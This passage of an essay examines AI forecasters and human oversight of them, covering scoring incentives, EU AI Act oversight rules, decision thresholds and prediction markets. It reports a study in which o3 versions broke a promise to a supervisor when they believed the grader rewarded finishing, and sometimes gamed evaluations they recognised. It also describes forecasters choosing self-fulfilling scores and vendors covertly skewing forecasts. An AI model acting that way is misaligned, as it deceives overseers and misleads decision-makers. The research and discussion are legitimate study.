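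*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate forecasts are always possible when a forecast influences the event it predicts, but shows that they are often undesirable. Suppose a widely trusted AI forecaster publishes the chance that a bank will fail. If it publishes 5%, customers stay calm and the chance is 5%, but if it publishes 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 99%. Both forecasts would be accurate. But the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.0475 for the first and 0.0099 for the second, so a forecaster that pursued only a good score would publish 99%, even though the bank would then probably fail. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) describes this incentive to choose whichever self-fulfilling answer scores best.

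Scoring can reward exaggeration too. Suppose the risk of war is 30% if nobody expects one, and each percentage point in the published forecast lowers the risk by half a point because the government prepares more. A forecast of 20% would be accurate, because it would lower the risk to 20%, and its expected score would be 0.160. A forecast of 27.5% would be much too high, because it would lower the risk to about 16%, but its expected score would be better, at 0.149, because the outcome would be easier to predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) finds that, under reasonable assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never one that the forecaster would still believe after publishing it.

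This incentive affects a system only if its training rewards forecasts that people have acted on. Training on past events, or on forecasts nobody sees, gives it no chance to influence the outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes another safeguard, in which forecasters compete for a fixed reward by predicting what would happen under each possible decision. Honest prediction is then the best strategy in theory, but the only test was in a toy environment.

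### Does good behaviour depend on the score?

A system that tries to be accurate and one that tries to get a good score can give exactly the same forecasts on resolved questions, but their forecasts might differ on questions that will never be resolved.

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, looked for this kind of difference outside forecasting. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), they studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse.

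Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete a coding task. Copies of a late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model had apparently become more sensitive during training to what it believed the grader rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

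People can grade a forecast about next month against the outcome, so a system that seeks good grades has to be accurate. For a forecast about 2040, or about the effect of calling up the reservists, the only available grader may be a person or another model that judges whether the reasoning sounds convincing. The system might then give the answer its reader seems to expect, and people could not detect this from its excellent record on short-range questions.

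The study is only indirect evidence for this, because it covered a single training run, used mostly short coding tasks, and did not test forecasting. A system that has learned to forecast by looking up base rates and weighing the news may do the same even on questions that no one will score.

The minister's staff could look for a difference by asking many questions that resolve within a month, each in two separate runs. In one run, they would tell the system that its forecast would be scored against the outcome. In the other, they would tell it that a panel of generals who expect war would grade the forecast. If the second forecasts were consistently higher, the system would be adjusting its numbers to suit its readers. But it might recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes did so when the instructions stated what the grader wanted, and then gave the answers they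 thought the testers would like. Partly for that reason, the researchers used training to change the models' beliefs, which a ministry usually can't do with a system it rents from a company.

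## What should human overseers still decide?

Even if the system passes every test her staff can devise, the minister has to settle who makes the final decision when it disagrees with her analysts. European Union law leaves the final decision to people, at least for systems that its AI Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the rule, which requires companies to build these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output, and to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it, which the Act calls automation bias.

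The rule doesn't apply yet. The Council of the EU approved a delay on 29 June 2026, according to its *Timeline*. Stand-alone high-risk systems must now comply from 2 December 2027, and those built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

Even then, it probably won't cover the minister's system. The list of stand-alone high-risk uses in *Annex III* includes systems that predict whether a borrower will repay, whether an offender will reoffend or whether a traveller poses a security risk, but it doesn't mention forecasts of wars or prices. The text held by the Emerging Technology Observatory also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act therefore requires human oversight for many predictions about individual people but few about world events.

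### False comfort

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee those algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies call for, so the policies make faulty tools look safer than they are. In an op-ed he co-wrote, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), he warned against treating even "meaningful" human involvement as a cure. Human oversight nonetheless remains the default safeguard in American plans for government AI, according to Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026).

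Green was worried about bad algorithms, but when a forecaster is better than its overseers, requiring their signature can do a different kind of harm, because they may reject correct answers. Article 14 warns overseers about relying too much on the machine, but not about rejecting answers that are right. An analyst who wants to prove that she doesn't approve forecasts automatically can do so most visibly by changing them, and most bail judges who overrode a risk score made their decisions worse.

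Mitchell and colleagues add that weak oversight could damage the system as well as the overseer. Developers often train AI on people's reactions to it. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, and the developer counts each approval as a success, the system will learn to write summaries that are easy to approve. An AI forecaster is partly protected from this on questions whose outcomes its developer can use for training.

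Mitchell and colleagues suggest measuring oversight instead of assuming it works. An employer can plant known errors in the machine's output and count how many the overseer catches. It can also track whether she spends less time on each review while approving just as much. They admit that this is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to game it. The results are also imprecise, since an analyst who catches 10 of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a true catch rate from 30% to 70%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones.

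There is still good reason to keep a person in charge, because Parliament can question a minister and voters can remove her, and neither can do that to software. It makes little sense to hold her responsible for a forecast she can't check, but it is reasonable to hold her responsible for how she used it.

### One forecast, two decisions

On the usual division of labour, the machine supplies the probabilities, and people choose the questions, the values, the acceptable risk and the action. A simple calculation shows how much this leaves to people. Suppose that calling up the reservists costs C and would prevent losses of L if war came, and that it has no effect on the chance of war, p. The call-up is worth its cost if

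p × L > C, or in other words if p > C/L.

Suppose two countries each face a 12% chance of war, and each would lose an extra €20 billion if war caught it unprepared. The expected loss from being unprepared is 12% of €20 billion, or €2.4 billion. In the first country, calling up the reservists costs €1 billion, so the minister should order it. In the second, the reservists also staff the hospitals and bring in the harvest, so calling them up costs €5 billion and the minister should not do it. A call-up is worth its cost when the chance of war is above 5% in the first country and above 25% in the second.

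It matters who is right about the probability when the two forecasts fall on opposite sides of the threshold. In the first country, the analysts' 30% and the system's 12% both lead to a call-up, so nobody needs to resolve the disagreement. In the second, the two forecasts lead to opposite decisions.

No forecaster can set the threshold. A machine can estimate how many people would die in a war, but the €20 billion figure also depends on a judgment about how much the country should spend to save a life. If the second minister gave the losses twice as much weight, her threshold would fall to 12.5%, and she would only just decide against a call-up. She might also spend more than the expected loss to avoid a defeat the country could never recover from, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back.

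The calculation changes if the call-up affects the chance of war. Suppose a war would cost the first country €40 billion with the reservists ready and €60 billion without them. If the chance of war is 12% either way, the expected cost is €5.8 billion with a call-up (including the €1 billion for the call-up itself) and €7.2 billion without. But if the call-up alarms the neighbour and raises the chance of war to 16%, the expected cost with a call-up rises to €7.4 billion, which makes it the worse choice. The minister therefore needs one forecast of the chance of war with a call-up and another without, and AI forecasters are weaker at conditional forecasts like these.

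### How the question shapes the answer

People can influence a decision by choosing what period the AI forecasts. If the chance of war is 12% over the next six months and the risk then stays the same, the chance over a year is about 23%. Officials can make a military call-up seem more justified by asking about twelve months, or less justified by asking about six, while reporting the AI's answer accurately.

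The list of options matters as much. Suppose the second country could call up only its air-defence crews, for €0.5 billion, and that this would prevent €8 billion of the losses. The expected saving is €0.96 billion, which is more than the cost, so the smaller call-up is worth doing although the full one is not. A minister who asks only about the full call-up will do nothing. An AI system might well suggest the smaller option if asked for alternatives, so people don't have to think of every question themselves, but somebody has to decide which outcomes are worth asking about.

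Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that he doesn't want an AI to tell people how to vote. He would have it describe what the country might look like under each candidate and let the voter decide which is better. But any short description has to leave things out, so a voter who reads about the risk of a recession may choose differently from one who reads about the courts, even if every probability is correct.

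His other example is a person who asks whether to get married and learns that there is an 85% chance of divorce within five years. The choice is still formally theirs, but many people would take the number as the answer, even though it covers only divorce, which may not be what they care about most. A forecast about divorce is easy to score, but it is much harder to write a scorable question about whether a marriage was worth having.

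The same could happen to the minister. After the system has been right for several years, if she acts on a 12% chance of war and no war follows, she will find it hard to explain why she acted. She could protect herself by writing down her threshold for acting, and her reasons for it, before she sees the forecast. Her critics could then argue with the threshold. She doesn't need the forecast if she can't name any probability that would change her decision. If she keeps moving the threshold after seeing the forecast, she is probably deferring to it instead of using her own judgment.

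### Comparing the arrangements

There are several ways to organise the work between the minister's analysts and the machines.

| Arrangement | What it preserves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts record their own forecasts first | Their skill and private information, and a record of who believed what | Staff time, and analysts may cling to their first number |
| The ministry adopts the machine's forecasts and audits them later | Speed and the machine's accuracy | Facts that only people have, and mistakes come to light after the decision |
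| People review only flagged forecasts | Their attention for doubtful cases | Mistakes that nothing flags |
| Several competing AI forecasters answer each question | Protection against one biased supplier | Extra fees, and false confidence when they share a mistake |
| A prediction market serves as a common reference | A public number that no single company sets | Secrecy, and disputes over the wording of questions |

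Full delegation suits decisions that are frequent and small and whose outcomes are soon known, such as how much fuel to order for each base. One bad forecast does little damage, and auditors soon have enough outcomes to judge the system's accuracy. They can also check, without waiting for outcomes, whether the system's cited sources contain the information it attributes to them. Neither check helps much with decisions about war, because the first clear sign of a mistake could be an invasion.

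For large, rare decisions, it makes more sense to have analysts record their own forecasts before they see the AI's. If five analysts each spend a day on each of five questions a year, the ministry pays for 25 working days. It gets independent forecasts, which it can weigh using a formula, and its analysts get some practice.

A system's own confidence can be a poor guide to its mistakes, so the ministry would do better to flag for review forecasts that lie close to the threshold for a decision, forecasts on which two systems disagree, and cases where an analyst can name a fact the system lacked. It should also check a random sample of the rest, though that sample may need to be large. Suppose the ministry gets 1,000 forecasts a year, 20 of them have a serious fault, and the 100 it flags include 12 of the faulty ones. If analysts then review 50 of the other 900, they have only about a 37%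 chance of finding any of the remaining eight. They would have to review about 280 to raise that chance to 95%.

Comparing competing AI forecasters is a better way to expose a deliberate bias than a shared mistake. Alexander thinks some forecasters may become biased because of the companies that build them, the governments that regulate them or the material used to train them. If one company deliberately skewed its forecasts, they should differ noticeably from its rivals'.

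When people's AI forecasters disagree, Alexander suggests they use prediction markets. He expects these markets to be useful because everyone can refer to the same price. They would no longer be needed for their accuracy, since anyone could get a good forecast from an AI. People could also see which AI to trust, because the better forecasters would win money from the worse ones. AI also makes forecasting so cheap that hundreds of agents could bet on questions too obscure to interest human traders.

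Alexander hopes that this many agents would reduce the error to the lowest possible level. That seems too optimistic if the agents make many of the same mistakes. He also acknowledges that traders exploit badly worded questions, and that some have threatened journalists whose reporting would cost them money. A defence ministry also can't post questions about its secret plans on a public market, and the neighbouring state can see the market's prices too.

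### Prediction as power

All these arrangements depend on whoever owns the forecaster or writes its questions. In her book *Prophecy*, quoted by Kirkus Reviews, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that predictions are often "power moves disguised as quests for knowledge". On The Maybe's podcast *Beware the AI Prophets*, she calls a prediction a command disguised as a description. The podcast gives the example of a technology executive who says that AI will be doing your job next year. If enough companies believe him, they buy his product and reorganise around it, which makes the prediction come true.

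Véliz also argues that no prediction can be a fact, because facts belong to the past and the present. In her view, even a weather app whose 60% forecasts come true 60% of the time offers at best an educated guess. The Philosopher's *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026) raises the obvious counterexample that two plus two will still equal four tomorrow. The minister does not need to settle this dispute, because the app's record is a fact about the past and Véliz accepts that such a guess can be very useful.

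Véliz's argument about power is stronger, but it applies to some forecasts much more than others. A rain forecast doesn't affect whether it rains. But if a lender refuses a loan because it predicts the borrower will default, nobody can find out whether the prediction was right. Predictions about people are Véliz's main target. In a passage quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, she says that companies would be less interested in watching people if they weren't trying to predict their lives. A forecast of war falls in between, because it can't cause a war by itself, but a leaked forecast of a 60% chance of war might lead the neighbouring country to mobilise first.

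Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, recommends asking who is making a prediction, who would benefit if people believed it, and what evidence supports it. An AI forecaster's public record is better evidence than the executives she was criticising could offer. But its average score is little help in judging whether its owner has an interest in a particular answer. Suppose the company that runs the minister's system also sells to arms manufacturers, and quietly raises a correct forecast of 12% to 15%. This adds only 0.0009 to the expected Brier score, too little for any leaderboard to detect, but a government with a threshold of 14% would call up its reservists.

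### The case for starting early

The optimists' best argument is that cheap forecasts could spread this power. Alexander points out that hiring human superforecasters can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, so only a few institutions do it. An opposition politician or a local newspaper can now ask an AI forecaster about the risk of war for a few dollars. If everyone can see that the risk is about 12%, the minister can't frighten parliament with a much higher number unless she can cite secret evidence, and the debate can move on to whether 12% is high enough to justify acting.

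Alexander doubts that this will improve politics quickly, because people who already have a well-informed AI on their phones still repeat false claims that they could check with it. He thinks experts lost public trust by making some very bad calls in the late 2010s and early 2020s, and he hopes that a run of very good ones from AI might gradually rebuild it.

Lukas Finnveden argues in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) that people shouldn't wait for AI to become good at forecasting and strategy by itself. AI companies could work steadily on those skills, or they could use their systems almost entirely for technical research. People who reason poorly also have trouble recognising better methods, so a society that starts out with unreliable AI advice may keep relying on it.

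He wants AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful forecasting systems at about the same time, so that each can check the others. He also wants institutions with different political loyalties to test the systems, so that most people can find a tester they trust. One of his proposed tests would help with the arms manufacturers. Evaluators would ask a system pairs of questions that differ only in whether they touch its developer's commercial interests, and compare its answers. In another test, researchers would build AI advisers that mislead people as subtly as possible, to see whether the people notice.

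Finnveden has doubts about parts of his own plan. He isn't sure that impressive demonstrations would change the minds of people in power. He also expects much of today's work on better forecasting methods to become irrelevant within a couple of years, as more capable models arrive and large companies spend more. That worry seems well founded, since specialised forecasting systems were only about nine months ahead of ordinary models. It applies less to public records and independent testers, which become more useful the longer they exist.

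His most persuasive reason for acting early is that people more readily support a method for finding the truth before they know its results. Most people think their own beliefs are correct, so they expect a good forecaster to agree with them. Alexander's reaction to the low forecasts for his treaty shows how quickly that support can fade. A government and its opposition could agree now on which forecasters to consult about next year's budget, and on who will check them, before either knows which side the forecasts will favor.
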